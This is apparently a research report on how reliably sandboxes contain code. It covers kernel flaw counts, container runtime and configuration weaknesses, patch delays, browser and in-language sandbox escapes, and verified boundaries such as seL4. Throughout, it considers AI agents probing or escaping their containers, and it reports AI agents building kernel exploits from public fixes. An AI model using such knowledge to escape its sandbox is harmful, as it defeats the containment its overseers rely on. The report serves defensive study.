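In 2026, Kroah-Hartman published a graph of the numbered flaws fixed in each Linux release. The count stayed near 500 from version 6.9 to 6.19, then roughly doubled with version 7.0. TechSpot (2026) puts version 7.2 at more than 1,500 and expects the next release to pass 2,000. Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* gives a figure of nearly 2,000 for version 7.2 from the same graph. Shehada and Qian's yearly counts also jumped, from 2,831 numbered kernel flaws in 2024 and 2,439 in 2025 to 5,031 in the first nine months of 2026.

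These totals include many minor flaws. Since February 2024, the kernel's developers have issued their own CVE numbers, and they give one to almost any fix that could affect security. Most of the flaws are low priority or are in obsolete drivers (the code that operates particular devices) that few machines use.

The rise reflects better searching. When another developer posted a similar graph, Kroah-Hartman, writing as gregkh, joked that "some random tools got a bit better in finding bugs". Much of what the tools are finding is old. He also noted that version 5.15, released in 2021, introduced more flaws than any other release.

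Suppose the kernel contains 10,000 flaws, and developers find and fix 5 percent of them during one release cycle. The count for that release is 500, and 9,500 flaws remain. If better tools raise the share to 20 percent, the count is 2,000 and 8,000 flaws remain, so the kernel with the higher count is safer. The same count could also come from a kernel that is getting worse, if programmers add flaws faster than they remove them. Fixes can introduce new errors, and Kroah-Hartman estimates that even the best AI models are still wrong a quarter of the time.

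A better indicator would be how often separate searches find the same flaw. If two independent searches each find 100 flaws and have 50 in common, the total is probably around 200. If they have only 5 in common, it is nearer 2,000. This method tends to underestimate the total because it wrongly assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. But steadily growing overlap would suggest that undiscovered flaws were running out, which a count of fixes can't show.

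Deleting code is a more reliable way to remove flaws. In 2026 the maintainers removed a batch of old drivers and all the kernel's code for ISDN, an obsolete kind of digital telephone line. That eliminated dozens of numbered flaws, along with any undiscovered ones in the deleted code.

In the meantime, the growing number of reports makes the defenders' job harder. The kernel's maintainers received five to ten security reports a day in 2026, up from two or three a week two years earlier. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable." When 432 kernel CVEs arrived together in July, Jan Schaumann wrote to a security mailing list that ranking individual kernel changes was no longer feasible (quoted in a reply by Alsawaf (2026), *432 Linux kernel CVEs*). System administrators who can't tell which fixes matter have to install all of them.

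### Flaws in the software that starts containers

Some escapes need no kernel flaw. The container runtime runs as root on the host while it handles files and settings that may come from an untrusted container, so a mistake can give the container access to part of the host. Docker and most Kubernetes systems use a runtime called runc.

In February 2019, runc's maintainers disclosed that a malicious container could overwrite the runc program on the host. The attacker's code would run as root the next time the host used runc. In January 2024, the security firm Snyk revealed that runc could leave a host directory open when it started a container, which gave the container a way to reach the host's files. In November 2025, the maintainers fixed three more flaws that each let a container misdirect runc while it was setting up protected files. An attacker could use them to change the host's kernel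 settings.

Most of these attacks require some control over how a container starts, such as the ability to supply its image (the package of files it runs from). An agent that can only run commands in a container someone else prepared usually lacks that control. But many coding agents build and start containers as part of their normal work, and an operator who allows this exposes the container runtime to whatever the agent writes.

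Add-ons to the runtime carry the same risk. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives containers access to graphics processors, so it is standard on machines that run AI models. In July 2025 the security firm Wiz published a flaw in it that let a malicious container image take over the host, because a privileged part of the toolkit trusted a setting from the image. Wiz estimated that 37 percent of cloud environments had vulnerable installations. It had demonstrated the exploit that May at the Pwn2Own contest in Berlin and won $30,000, a fifth of the prize for the ESXi escape at the same event.

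A container host that runs AI workloads has a larger trusted computing base than a plain one, because the operator has to trust NVIDIA's toolkit as well as the kernel and runc. Filtering the container's system calls does little to protect against flaws in runc or the toolkit, because both make their own calls from the host side.

### Settings that leave the container open

Attackers don't need a software flaw to escape if the operator has configured the container insecurely. An operator may start a container in "privileged" mode, as the Daytona product did by default, or share the host's files with it. Another common mistake is to expose the interface that controls Docker. Anyone who can send commands to Docker can start a new container with hardly any restrictions.

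Such mistakes enabled some of the best-documented attacks on container systems. In 2018 the security firm RedLock found that intruders had entered a Tesla Kubernetes control panel that had no password. They used the company's machines to mine cryptocurrency, and one container held keys to Tesla's storage in Amazon's cloud. The following year Palo Alto Networks described Graboid, a worm that had spread to more than 2,000 Docker hosts whose owners had left the control interface open to the internet. Neither attack required a flaw in the kernel or runc.

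The available evidence doesn't establish what share of escapes misconfigurations cause. Researchers can scan the internet for open control panels, and owners notice when someone else's mining program is using their processors, but an intruder who uses a kernel flaw to read another tenant's files leaves much less evidence. Misconfigurations also have no register comparable to CVE, so comparisons based on published flaws leave them out.

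In most cases, attackers will probably try insecure settings first, because these, like stolen passwords, take far less effort to use than a new exploit. An AI agent exploring its container is also likely to find a shared directory or a forgotten password before it finds a new kernel flaw.

An operator can check a container's settings before the agent starts and keep checking them automatically, but no similar check will reveal the next flaw like GhostLock. Once the settings are right, most of the remaining risk comes from flaws that nobody has found or whose fixes have not yet arrived.

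### The patch gap

Linux is open-source software, so attackers can see from a published fix where the flaw was. A fix normally enters the main version of the kernel first. Developers copy it to the older versions they still support, and each distribution or device maker then builds and tests its own update. Finally, the owner has to install the update and, in most cases, restart the machine.

The fix for Copy Fail entered the main version on April 1, four weeks before the announcement, and distributions were still delivering it in May. Anyone who recognized in April why the change mattered would have had a head start. Users had no fix for Dirty Frag when its exploit came out. Early patches also sometimes fail to solve the problem. In *Zack's Kernel News*, Brown quotes a Linux user who complained that incomplete fixes and surprise disclosures had forced several new versions within days.

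By October, attackers could exploit a kernel flaw over the network without first having an account or a container on the machine. Anthropic reported that it had used the flaw, an error in the kernel's networking code, to run commands as root on servers that use multipath TCP, which sends one connection over several routes. Ubuntu and Red Hat had no fix ready when the flaw became public, according to The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026).

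Kroah-Hartman's slides give the average time to exploit a flaw as 63 days in 2018, 32 in 2020, five in 2024 and minus seven in 2026. The negative number means that, on average, attacks began a week before the fix came out. These averages can cover only flaws that somebody exploited, so they don't show that attackers use most flaws within days. Still, the drop makes it hard to defend waiting a month to install updates, which was once normal practice.

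Shehada and Qian tested how quickly an attacker could turn a public fix into a working attack. They gave an AI agent the fix, the source code of an affected Android kernel and a virtual phone for experiments. The agent had to trigger the flaw from an ordinary app and then gain root. To prevent cheating, the researchers ran each finished app on a fresh virtual phone that the agent couldn't access, and blocked web searches so it couldn't copy a published exploit.

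The agents exploited 17 of the 38 flaws they had been able to trigger. A successful exploit took a median of 14.3 hours of agent time and cost $321. Including screening and failed attempts, each success cost $1,692, close to OpenAI's figure for its own, quite different project. Adapting an exploit to a newer kernel of the same line cost a median of $11.59, and adapted exploits worked in 12 of 14 trials on real Pixel phones.

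The fixes took far longer, reaching the Pixel 9 or Pixel 10 a median of 181 days after they were published. That figure is based on only eight combinations of flaw and phone, but it probably does not overstate the delay, because nine further combinations were still unfixed after a median of at least 154 days. Of the Pixel software versions the researchers examined, 64 percent contained at least one of the studied flaws with an already public CVE number on the day they were released.

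Phones are a poor guide to how long servers wait for fixes, because a server's administrator can install a distribution's update within hours, while a phone's owner depends on the maker. But the causes of delay apply beyond phones. Only three of the 17 flaws had appeared in Android's security bulletins, so anyone relying on those bulletins would not have known to hurry with the other 14. Publicity did not always bring a quick fix either. A detailed account of how to exploit GhostLock on Android came out 62 days before the Pixel fix.

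If exploitable flaws become public at a rate of λ a year and each stays open on a machine for *T* years, the machine has λ*T* open flaws on average. If the flaws arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance that at least one is open at a given moment is 1 − e^(−λ*T*). At ten flaws a year, a six-month delay in fixing them leaves the machine with five open flaws on average, and it almost always has at least one. Cutting the delay to two weeks lowers the chance of an open flaw to about 32 percent.

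If AI tools raise the rate to 40 a year while the delay stays at two weeks, the chance of an open hole rises to about 78 percent. A wave of discoveries can therefore put users in more danger for a time, even though it leaves the kernel with fewer flaws. To get back to 32 percent, the operator would have to install fixes within three and a half days.

After Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, Sasha Levin, who helps maintain the stable Linux releases, suggested a "killswitch" that would let administrators disable a vulnerable kernel function on a running machine without waiting for a patch. Programs that need the function would stop working properly, but a host that only runs an agent's code may need few such programs. The operator of such a host can also block unneeded parts of the kernel from the start, as Google did with io_uring. Blocking them in advance also protects against flaws that nobody has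 announced.

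## How often are browser and in-language sandboxes broken?

By November 10, 2026, Google had patched eight Chrome zero-days that attackers had used that year, as many as in all of 2025. Six of the eight probably let attackers run code only inside the browser's sandbox, so the attackers needed at least one more flaw to take over the computer. Sandboxes built inside a programming language often lack this second barrier. Two of the best known, Java's Security Manager and the JavaScript library vm2, failed so often that their developers abandoned them, though vm2 has since returned.

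### Why an attacker usually needs two flaws

Early browsers ran as a single process with all the user's privileges, so a mistake in the code that decoded images could let a web page install malware. When Google launched Chrome in 2008, its developers assumed such mistakes would continue. They wrote in *A new approach to browser security* (Chromium Blog, 2008) that "code perfection is something almost impossible to achieve" in a project of that size.

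*The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, by Barth, Jackson and Reis, describes how the browser divides its work between the restricted and privileged processes introduced earlier. The restricted process, called the renderer, turns a web page's code into a picture of the page. The privileged one, called the browser process, stores the user's passwords and history and deals with the network and the operating system. Most of the risky work goes to the renderer. To show a website's small icon, for example, the browser process downloads the image and passes it to the renderer, which decodes it and sends back plain pixels. A flaw in the image decoder then gives an attacker control of the renderer but not of the browser process.

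A hijacked renderer can't upload arbitrary files, because the browser process opens the file-selection window and records which files the user chose. To escape the sandbox, the attacker needs another flaw, which may be in the browser process, a more privileged helper process, or the operating system's kernel.

Barth and colleagues tested Chromium's design against flaws that Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched in the year to July 2008. Of 54 flaws that let an attacker run code, 38 were in components that Chromium puts in the sandboxed renderer. By this estimate, the design would have made 70 percent of the flaws harder to exploit, though an attacker with a second flaw could still have succeeded. Another 11 were in components in the browser process, and eight of those came from passing unchecked requests to the operating system. More sandboxing would have done little about these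 eight, since a browser has to make such requests at some point.

Code inside the sandbox can still do damage. In the 2008 design, an attacker who controlled a renderer could read the user's cookies for every website, and a cookie is often enough to get into an email account. Chrome later added Site Isolation, which keeps different websites in separate processes. *Chrome Security / Site Isolation & Spectre* (Reis, 2019) reports that the browser had more than five million lines of C++, up from about 1.7 million in 2008, so the amount of code that might contain a flaw had roughly tripled.

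### What the zero-day lists count

Google's Project Zero team, which hunts for zero-days, has tracked those found in real attacks since July 2014. Its *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (2022) reports 58 across all products, more than double the previous record of 28. Fourteen were in Chromium, including ten that let attackers run code in the renderer and two sandbox escapes.

The list may undercount sandbox escapes, so these numbers don't show that most attackers stayed inside the sandbox. Investigators often recover only part of an exploit chain, and an escape may use a flaw in Windows or Android, which the list records under that product instead of the browser.

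Google Project Zero treats every zero-day on its list as a failure by the attacker, who wanted to keep the flaw secret. Nobody knows what share of zero-days defenders detect. The share probably differs between phones and desktop computers, so the team warns against using the list to compare them. Totals for past years also keep rising as defenders discover old attacks. By July 2023, the count for 2021 had reached 69, according to Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023).

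Google's threat intelligence group now publishes the main annual count of zero-days. It found 75 in 2024, down from 98 in 2023 (SecurityWeek, 2025), and browser zero-days fell by about a third. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 for 2025, with browsers accounting for less than 10 percent, a record low. The group credits better browser defenses but also thinks attackers have become harder to observe, and its data can't separate the two explanations.

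The browser share also depends on how the group classifies flaws. Browsers accounted for less than 10 percent of the 90 flaws, or at most eight, but ThaiCERT's *Google Patches First Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (2026) lists eight for Chrome alone in 2025, and attackers also used flaws in Safari that year. The group probably counted some of these browser flaws as operating-system flaws.

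Four of Chrome's eight zero-days in 2025 were in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript inside the renderer. Three helped attackers leave the sandbox, and one leaked data between websites. The list for 2026 again consists mostly of flaws that work inside the sandbox:

| Patched in 2026 | Component | What it gave the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| February | CSS (page styling) | Code inside the sandbox |
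| March | Skia (2D graphics) | Not public |
| March | V8 | Probably code inside the sandbox |
| April | Dawn (graphics for web pages) | A further step after taking over the renderer |
| June | V8 | Code inside the sandbox |
| September | V8 | Code inside the sandbox |
| September | V8 | Probably code inside the sandbox |
| November | XML | Probably code inside the sandbox |

The months and components up to September come from Security Affairs' *Google fixes the seventh actively exploited Chrome zero-day of 2026* (2026), and the November flaw comes from Kovacs's *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year* (2026). The entries marked "probably" are inferences from where Chromium normally runs the affected code. Only the April flaw clearly belongs to a later stage of an attack, because an attacker must already control the renderer to use it (Help Net Security, *Google fixes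 Chrome zero-day with in-the-wild exploit (CVE-2026-5281)*, 2026).

Attackers who had one of the other flaws may have only stolen data from inside the sandbox. If they escaped it, they used an escape that nobody has publicly linked to the attack. The 2026 list therefore gives a minimum for attacks on the renderer, but very little information about how often attackers escaped the sandbox.

Attackers also exploit only a tiny share of known flaws. One Chrome release in September fixed 230 flaws, and another on December 1 fixed 229, of which Google rated 21 critical (Arntz (2026), in *21 critical vulnerabilities in the latest Chrome update*). Severity ratings poorly predict which flaws attackers will use. Google rated one of the exploited V8 flaws only medium, as SecurityWeek (2026) noted, and paid the student who reported it $2,500.

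### ForumTroll and the growing length of attacks

Kaspersky's *Operation ForumTroll* describes a wave of spyware infections that the security company detected in March 2025. Media outlets, universities and government bodies in Russia received emails inviting them to Primakov Readings, a Russian policy forum. Opening the personalized link in Chrome on Windows was enough to infect the computer.

The attackers had escaped Chrome's sandbox through a logic error in how it worked with Windows. Kaspersky's researchers wrote that the exploit bypassed the sandbox "as if it didn't even exist". It corrupted no memory and did nothing obviously forbidden, so defenses that look for corrupted memory would have had little to detect. Firefox's developers then checked their own browser and found a related flaw in how it worked with Windows, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chrome Zero-Day Actively Exploited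 in Attacks by Mem3nt0 mori*.

Kaspersky never obtained the exploit that gave the attackers control of the renderer, because doing so would have meant waiting for another wave of victims. Google's fix for the sandbox escape, released on March 25, was enough to block the whole attack. The attackers may still have had a working renderer exploit, but they needed a new way out.

Kaspersky (2025) later traced the group's spyware to 2022 and linked it to tools from Memento Labs, the successor to the Italian spyware company HackingTeam. The number of victims is not public. The case shows that attackers used a full escape from an up-to-date Chrome against many organizations, and that it was discovered only because one company's software detected it.

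Charrier and colleagues examined this escape and four others from 2025. Each depended on a particular operating system or graphics chip. Some earlier escapes attacked Chrome's own code and could in principle work on several systems. An attacker who wants to reach both Windows laptops and Android phones now probably needs a separate escape for each, and perhaps one for each brand of graphics chip.

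Attackers often escape the browser sandbox through graphics code because web pages can send it complicated data, it runs in a process with more privileges than the renderer, and it is close to the operating system's kernel drivers. Two Android attacks each combined three flaws, one in the renderer, one in the graphics software, and one in the kernel or a driver. In one of these attacks, the flaws had public ID numbers from 2023, 2024 and 2025. Either the targets were running old software, or attackers had been using the graphics flaw long before it was fixed.

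Firefox's developers plan to put graphics code into its own sandboxed process on every operating system during 2026. They have stopped paying the top reward for graphics flaws, according to Attack & Defense's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026). To count as a "sandbox escape", a flaw must now give control of an unsandboxed process. This definition is sensible, but under it Firefox could report fewer escapes after 2026 even if researchers found just as many graphics flaws.

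### What an escape costs

In August 2025, Google paid a researcher $250,000 for a Chrome sandbox escape, the most it offered for one at the time. SecurityWeek reported that the reward required a high-quality report and a demonstration that the exploit could run code. Google paid the same amount for the Januscape escape from KVM. In 2024, the largest reward in any of Google's bounty programs was $110,000. A critical graphics flaw listed in Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) earned its finder only $2,500. Google pays much of the difference for turning a flaw into a working attack.

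Google reduced its standard Chrome rewards in 2026 because AI tools had made it easy to produce long reports of little value (ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026)). Lower rewards after that date therefore don't indicate that Chrome became easier to break.

Pwn2Own contest results also suggest that escaping the sandbox is a large part of the work of compromising a browser. In 2024, Manfred Paul won $100,000 for taking over Firefox's renderer and then escaping its sandbox. The next year, Paul and a team from Palo Alto Networks each won $50,000 for taking over the renderer, but neither escaped the sandbox. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, credited recent changes to the sandbox for this. Two entries are too few to measure an improvement, and other buyers pay far more for exploits than the contest does. In 2024, the exploit broker Crowdfense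 advertised up to $3 million for Chrome exploits, twelve times Google's top reward.

The second barrier has made attacks more expensive. It has also made them shorter-lived, because a chain of flaws stops working when any one of them is fixed. Suppose each flaw remains usable for a year on average, and fixes arrive independently and at a steady rate. A chain of *k* flaws then lasts 1/*k* years on average, so an attack that needs three flaws lasts about four months. Attackers can replace a fixed flaw if they have a spare, but keeping spares for every flaw in the chain adds to the expense.

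Some attackers can still afford escapes. In 2025, for the first time, Google's analysts attributed more zero-days to spyware companies and their customers than to traditional government espionage groups. Customers don't need the skill to build an exploit chain themselves. AI models that can write browser exploits may reduce the price further. For now, two barriers seem to protect most people from criminals who attack at random, but not a journalist or official targeted by a well-funded customer.

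### Java's Security Manager

An in-language sandbox runs untrusted code in the same process as trusted code, with only the language's runtime to keep them apart. One example is V8, which is supposed to stop a web page's JavaScript from accessing memory outside its own objects. Attackers broke it at least four times in each of 2025 and 2026. Chrome can tolerate these failures because V8 runs inside a process that has few privileges.

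Java had no such backup. From 1996, browsers could run small Java programs called applets, and the Security Manager controlled what each applet could do. When an applet tried to open a file, Java's library first called the Security Manager to check that the applet had permission. From 1998, the runtime checked the whole chain of calls behind the request and refused it if any of the code involved lacked permission.

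That rule needed an exception, because an applet might legitimately need the library to read a font file that the applet itself wasn't allowed to open. Trusted library code could therefore tell the runtime to ignore its callers and check only the library's own privileges. If a library method did this carelessly, a hostile applet could use those privileges and potentially switch off the Security Manager altogether. Engineers call a privileged program tricked this way a confused deputy. Java's trusted computing base thus included a huge standard library, much of it written by people whose focus was fonts or sound rather than security.

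In *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation* (2016), Holzinger and colleagues analyzed 87 public Java exploits and traced them to nine recurring weaknesses, including confused deputies. Criminals bought kits that included Java exploits, and in January 2013 the US Department of Homeland Security advised people to disable Java in their browsers.

Chrome's sandbox did little to contain attacks on plug-ins such as Flash. Barth and colleagues had explained in 2008 that plug-ins ran outside the sandbox by default, with the user's full privileges, because existing ones would otherwise have stopped working. An attacker who exploited a flaw in such a plug-in therefore didn't need a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

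Browsers dropped the Java plug-in over the following years. Java's developers marked the Security Manager for removal in 2021 and permanently disabled it in Java 24, released in March 2025. They now recommend running untrusted Java code inside containers or virtual machines, or under the operating system's own restrictions.

### vm2

Node.js runs JavaScript outside a browser, usually on servers. Its vm module gives a script its own set of global variables, but the documentation warns that the module is not a security mechanism. The programmer Patrik Simek wrote vm2 to provide one. It places a checking layer, called a proxy, around every object that passes between the untrusted script and the program running it. By 2022, developers were downloading vm2 more than 16 million times a month.

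The library has to wrap every object that reaches a script. A script can obtain objects by calling a function, causing an error or waiting for a delayed result, and each version of JavaScript adds new ways to do so. If the library misses one object, the script can use it to reach the surrounding program and run commands with that program's privileges.

In October 2022, the security firm Oxeye disclosed a vm2 escape with the maximum severity score of 10. Researchers published three more critical escapes in April 2023 and another in May. After two further escapes that Simek could not fix within vm2's design, he discontinued the project in July. He told users to move to isolated-vm, a library that runs untrusted code in a separate V8 environment.

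Simek later resumed work on vm2. In January 2026, he fixed another critical escape, in how the library handled delayed results, and warned that people would probably find more. He was trying to build a boundary inside a language whose designers had never intended one, and he didn't control the engine that ran it, so it would be unfair to call him careless.

Java and vm2 also expose a large interface to untrusted code. A process under a tight system-call filter can make only a few dozen kinds of request, and its memory is separate from that of other processes. An untrusted script in vm2 can use nearly every feature of JavaScript, in any combination, and runs in the same memory as the host program's objects. Many of the resulting flaws are logic errors. An exploit for one can be a few lines long and work every time, whereas an attack that corrupts memory often crashes its target.

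WebAssembly avoids part of the difficulty because its designers planned for untrusted code. A WebAssembly program has its own block of memory and can call only the outside functions that the host has given it. This leaves a much smaller interface to check, although the engine that enforces these rules, which in Chrome is V8, can still contain flaws.

### In-language sandboxes in AI tools

Some AI tools still depend on this kind of boundary. Flowise, an open-source program for building AI agents, has used its own copy of vm2 to run users' JavaScript. The automation platform n8n, which many companies use to connect language models to their other software, restricted scripts by inspecting the code before running it. In January 2026, the security firm JFrog disclosed flaws that let logged-in users get past n8n's restrictions on JavaScript and Python. Such a platform often stores passwords and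 keys for every service it connects, so an escape can expose those services as well as the machine running the platform.

Hugging Face's agent library smolagents includes an interpreter that runs model-written Python while blocking dangerous imports and operations. Researchers reported an escape from it in 2025. Hugging Face warns users not to treat the interpreter as a security boundary and supports running the code in Docker or on a remote sandbox service instead.

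These sandboxes remain attractive because they start almost instantly and need no extra software. They can also catch ordinary mistakes, such as a model's program trying to delete the wrong directory. An operator who wants this convenience can copy Chrome's arrangement and run the interpreter in a separate process with no passwords, no network access and only a few permitted system calls. A script that escapes the in-language sandbox must then exploit a flaw in the kernel or in a service it can reach.

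## Can any boundary be proved, or shown by its record, to hold?

Amazon's Firecracker and Google's gVisor expose much less code to attackers than QEMU or the Linux kernel does. seL4, a small operating-system kernel, has a mathematical proof that its code follows its specification. In 2017, attackers who controlled one part of a helicopter's computer could not get through seL4 to the other parts. These systems are the best candidates for a boundary that holds, but none offers a complete guarantee. Firecracker's maintainers fixed a possible escape in April 2026, and the seL4 proof assumes that the processor works as documented, although many processors have not.

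### Firecracker and gVisor

Firecracker's designers left out most of the hardware that a virtual machine normally imitates. At launch, it gave guests little more than a disk, a network card, a text console and part of a keyboard controller, with no decades-old graphics card and no floppy drive like the one that contained the VENOM flaw. In 2020, Amazon's engineers reported that it had about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU. They wrote it in Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors.

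Firecracker runs as an ordinary process on the host, and a companion program called the jailer restricts what that process can do. An attacker who takes over Firecracker must therefore still escape the jailer's restrictions. The AWS bulletin *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) calls the jailer "a second line of defense" and announces a flaw in it that could let an attacker overwrite files on the host. The attacker already needed access to the host, so a program inside a microVM could not have used this flaw by itself.

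The flaw Amazon announced in April was more serious. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), a guest with root could make Firecracker write outside the memory meant for it, which would crash the process or potentially run the attacker's code on the host. Running code required further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel. The error was in an optional, faster way of connecting virtual devices, and only users who had switched it on were exposed. Amazon said none of its own services were affected and credited Anthropic with reporting the flaw. A summary by the security vendor Action1, *CVE-2026-5747*, found no verified attacks or public exploit code.

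An earlier flaw, from 2019, could also have let a guest corrupt Firecracker's memory. Firecracker has had a handful of published flaws, while Pan and colleagues counted 134 for QEMU in six years. But QEMU has about 28 times as much code. At QEMU's rate of flaws for its code size, Firecracker would have had about five in the same period. Firecracker's small size may therefore explain most of its better record, and that advantage shrinks as its developers add features. Turning off the option behind the April flaw may slow disks and networks, so some users will want to keep it on.

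Firecracker also depends on KVM, so a flaw in KVM can defeat it however good its own code is. The KVM flaws in nested virtualization matter only if the operator lets a microVM run its own virtual machines. But even for an ordinary guest, the host's kernel does much of the work of handling requests. Moore and Zenla cite attacks on Firecracker and a similar product, Kata, that exploited this forwarding of work to the host. Their own product uses Xen, a hypervisor that runs directly on the hardware, beneath any copy of Linux. This removes the Linux kernel from the boundary, but an exploitable flaw in Xen could still break it.

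gVisor protects the host's kernel by answering most system calls itself. A program inside it should not have been able to reach the Copy Fail flaw, for example, because its requests would not normally get as far as the host's cryptography code. An attacker would usually have to take over gVisor first and then find a second flaw through the few calls that gVisor may make. Google's developers wrote gVisor in Go, which also prevents most memory errors.

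Its published flaws are mostly mistakes in logic and permissions. One from 2018 could let an attacker rename files on the host, and one from 2025 gave unprivileged users access to restricted files. Moore and Zenla object that its sandboxes still share the host's kernel and file system, which could reveal sensitive data.

Neither Firecracker nor gVisor appears to have a publicly confirmed escape in a real attack, and an AI agent tried and failed to break out of Firecracker in a test. These records support choosing either one over a plain container, but they don't establish that the next flaw will also be in an optional feature.

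### What seL4's developers proved

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that does only the few jobs that no other program can do safely. It divides up memory and processor time, passes messages between programs and checks permissions. File systems, networking and most device drivers run outside it as ordinary processes. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, put its size at 10,000 lines of C, while Linux has tens of millions.

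A program on seL4 can use an object, such as a region of memory, only if it holds a capability for it. Unlike a Linux capability, an seL4 capability is a reference to one particular object combined with a set of rights over it. A program without a capability for another program's memory has no way to request that memory.

The developers wrote a specification, a precise mathematical description of what the kernel should do in response to every request. They then proved that the C code does nothing that the specification does not allow. If *B* stands for the set of possible behaviors, the result is

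*B*(code) ⊆ *B*(specification).

So any rule that the specification always obeys, such as "this program never writes to that memory", also holds for the code. A program checked each step of the proof, so the result does not depend on a human reader catching every mistake. According to seL4's own summary, the proof also rules out classes of errors such as buffer overflows (writing past the end of a block of memory). The unchecked memory address described at the start would have made the proof fail.

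Matching a specification is useful only if the specification keeps programs apart, so the developers proved that as well. Suppose an AI agent runs in component A and may only send messages to component B. Klein and colleagues describe a proof that A can never gain more authority than the access policy gives it. A second proof shows that A can change only what the policy allows, which here is at most its own state, B's message buffer and whether B is waiting for a message. A third proof, which requires stricter settings, shows that A can't learn about other components without permission. This proof covers hidden storage channels inside the kernel, one of the routes that worried Lampson, but not leaks through timing.

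On one family of Arm processors, the developers extended the proofs from the C code to the machine code that the processor runs. The proofs would therefore reveal an error introduced by the compiler, the program that translates C into machine code.

All these results depend on assumptions. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs assume that hand-written assembly code is correct and that the hardware works as the formal model predicts. They also assume that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly. Heiser (2019), in *Making the (Software) TCB Trustworthy*, noted that the kernel's startup was also still unverified.

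In the simple model used earlier, where *q* is the chance that a boundary has a flaw within the attacker's reach, a proof brings *q* to zero for the flaws it covers, leaving the chance that one of its assumptions is false. Engineers can examine a short list of assumptions one by one, which is a great improvement over Linux, where the flaw could be in any of millions of lines of code.

### The helicopter trial

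DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether such proofs could protect real vehicles in a program called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). It started with the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013, professional attackers hired by DARPA broke into the original version and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the helicopter's mission computer, which communicates with the ground and directs a separate flight computer. They first moved all the existing software into a virtual machine on seL4. Klein and colleagues point out that this step alone added no security, because an attacker who got into the virtual machine would still control everything that mattered. The benefit came from splitting the software up. The engineers rewrote the communication, cryptography and mission control code as separate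 components, in a language that prevents memory errors. They left the camera software in a virtual machine running ordinary Linux, which they expected to have flaws.

Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, describes the result as two partitions, one for the security-critical code and one for the camera. The attackers had root in the camera's partition from the start, along with all the source code and documentation. A hostile AI agent that had taken over its own virtual machine would be in a similar position, though few agents would know so much about the system around them.

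In February 2017, the attackers targeted the helicopter during a flight, using the camera software and a virus on a USB stick plugged in during maintenance. They compromised some subsystems but could not affect its safe operation. The worst they could do from the camera's partition was send false data to the mission software, which checked whatever it received. According to DARPA (2025), two test pilots were on board, and its team was confident enough in the verified software to risk their lives.

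Four years later, DARPA took a small drone protected by seL4 to the hacker convention DEF CON and invited people to steal it. According to seL4's website, they failed. Their failure adds little to the helicopter result, because convention attendees have only a few days and little reason to use a valuable zero-day there.

The helicopter trial is strong evidence that the design was sound, because the attackers knew it fully and started inside the system. But it was one trial by one team, and the proofs did not cover the whole system. The developers argued only informally from the separate components to the helicopter's overall security. They verified a model of the program that sets up permissions at startup, but not its actual code.

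The method also works best when the parts and their connections stay fixed. Klein and colleagues expect it to achieve less if the architecture changes while the system runs, or if security depends on many large trusted components. An AI agent that installs software and calls outside services is a harder case than a camera, which sends one type of data that a small program can check. A coding agent produces software that someone intends to run, and no small program can establish that arbitrary software is harmless.

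### Cheaper proofs

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years of expert work, of which roughly nine went into general tools and methods. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), a summary of a blog post by the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann, puts the proof at 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. At the same effort per line of code, proving Linux's roughly 40 million lines would take more than 90,000 person-years. It would probably take longer, because Linux runs on many processor cores at once and the verified version of seL4 uses only one.

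AI is quickly reducing the work of writing proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that this work suits language models unusually well because it doesn't matter if they make things up, since the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again. People only have to trust the checker, which is a small program.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem reported that Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The researchers took existing fuzz tests, which try many random inputs, and turned each into a mathematical claim about all inputs for Claude to prove.

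The work took a few weeks. It produced about 180 million lines of proof, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that each of 239 test programs exits normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. They assume that the program is single-threaded, has a fixed amount of memory, and runs on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor, a design that few cloud servers use. Library code that the test programs don't call may still have bugs.

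A sandbox boundary is harder to verify than any of these programs. A hypervisor serves several processor cores at once, while guests change the memory it is reading. PwnEscape and one of the exploited ESXi flaws arose from that kind of timing, which a single-threaded model leaves out. Avoiding crashes is also a weaker property than isolation. The ForumTroll attackers escaped Chrome's sandbox without corrupting any memory, so proving the code free of memory errors would not have prevented the escape.

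Other teams have removed some of these limits. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, the processor family most servers use. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's researchers proved security properties of the machine code behind the messaging app Signal, using AI agents that wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof.

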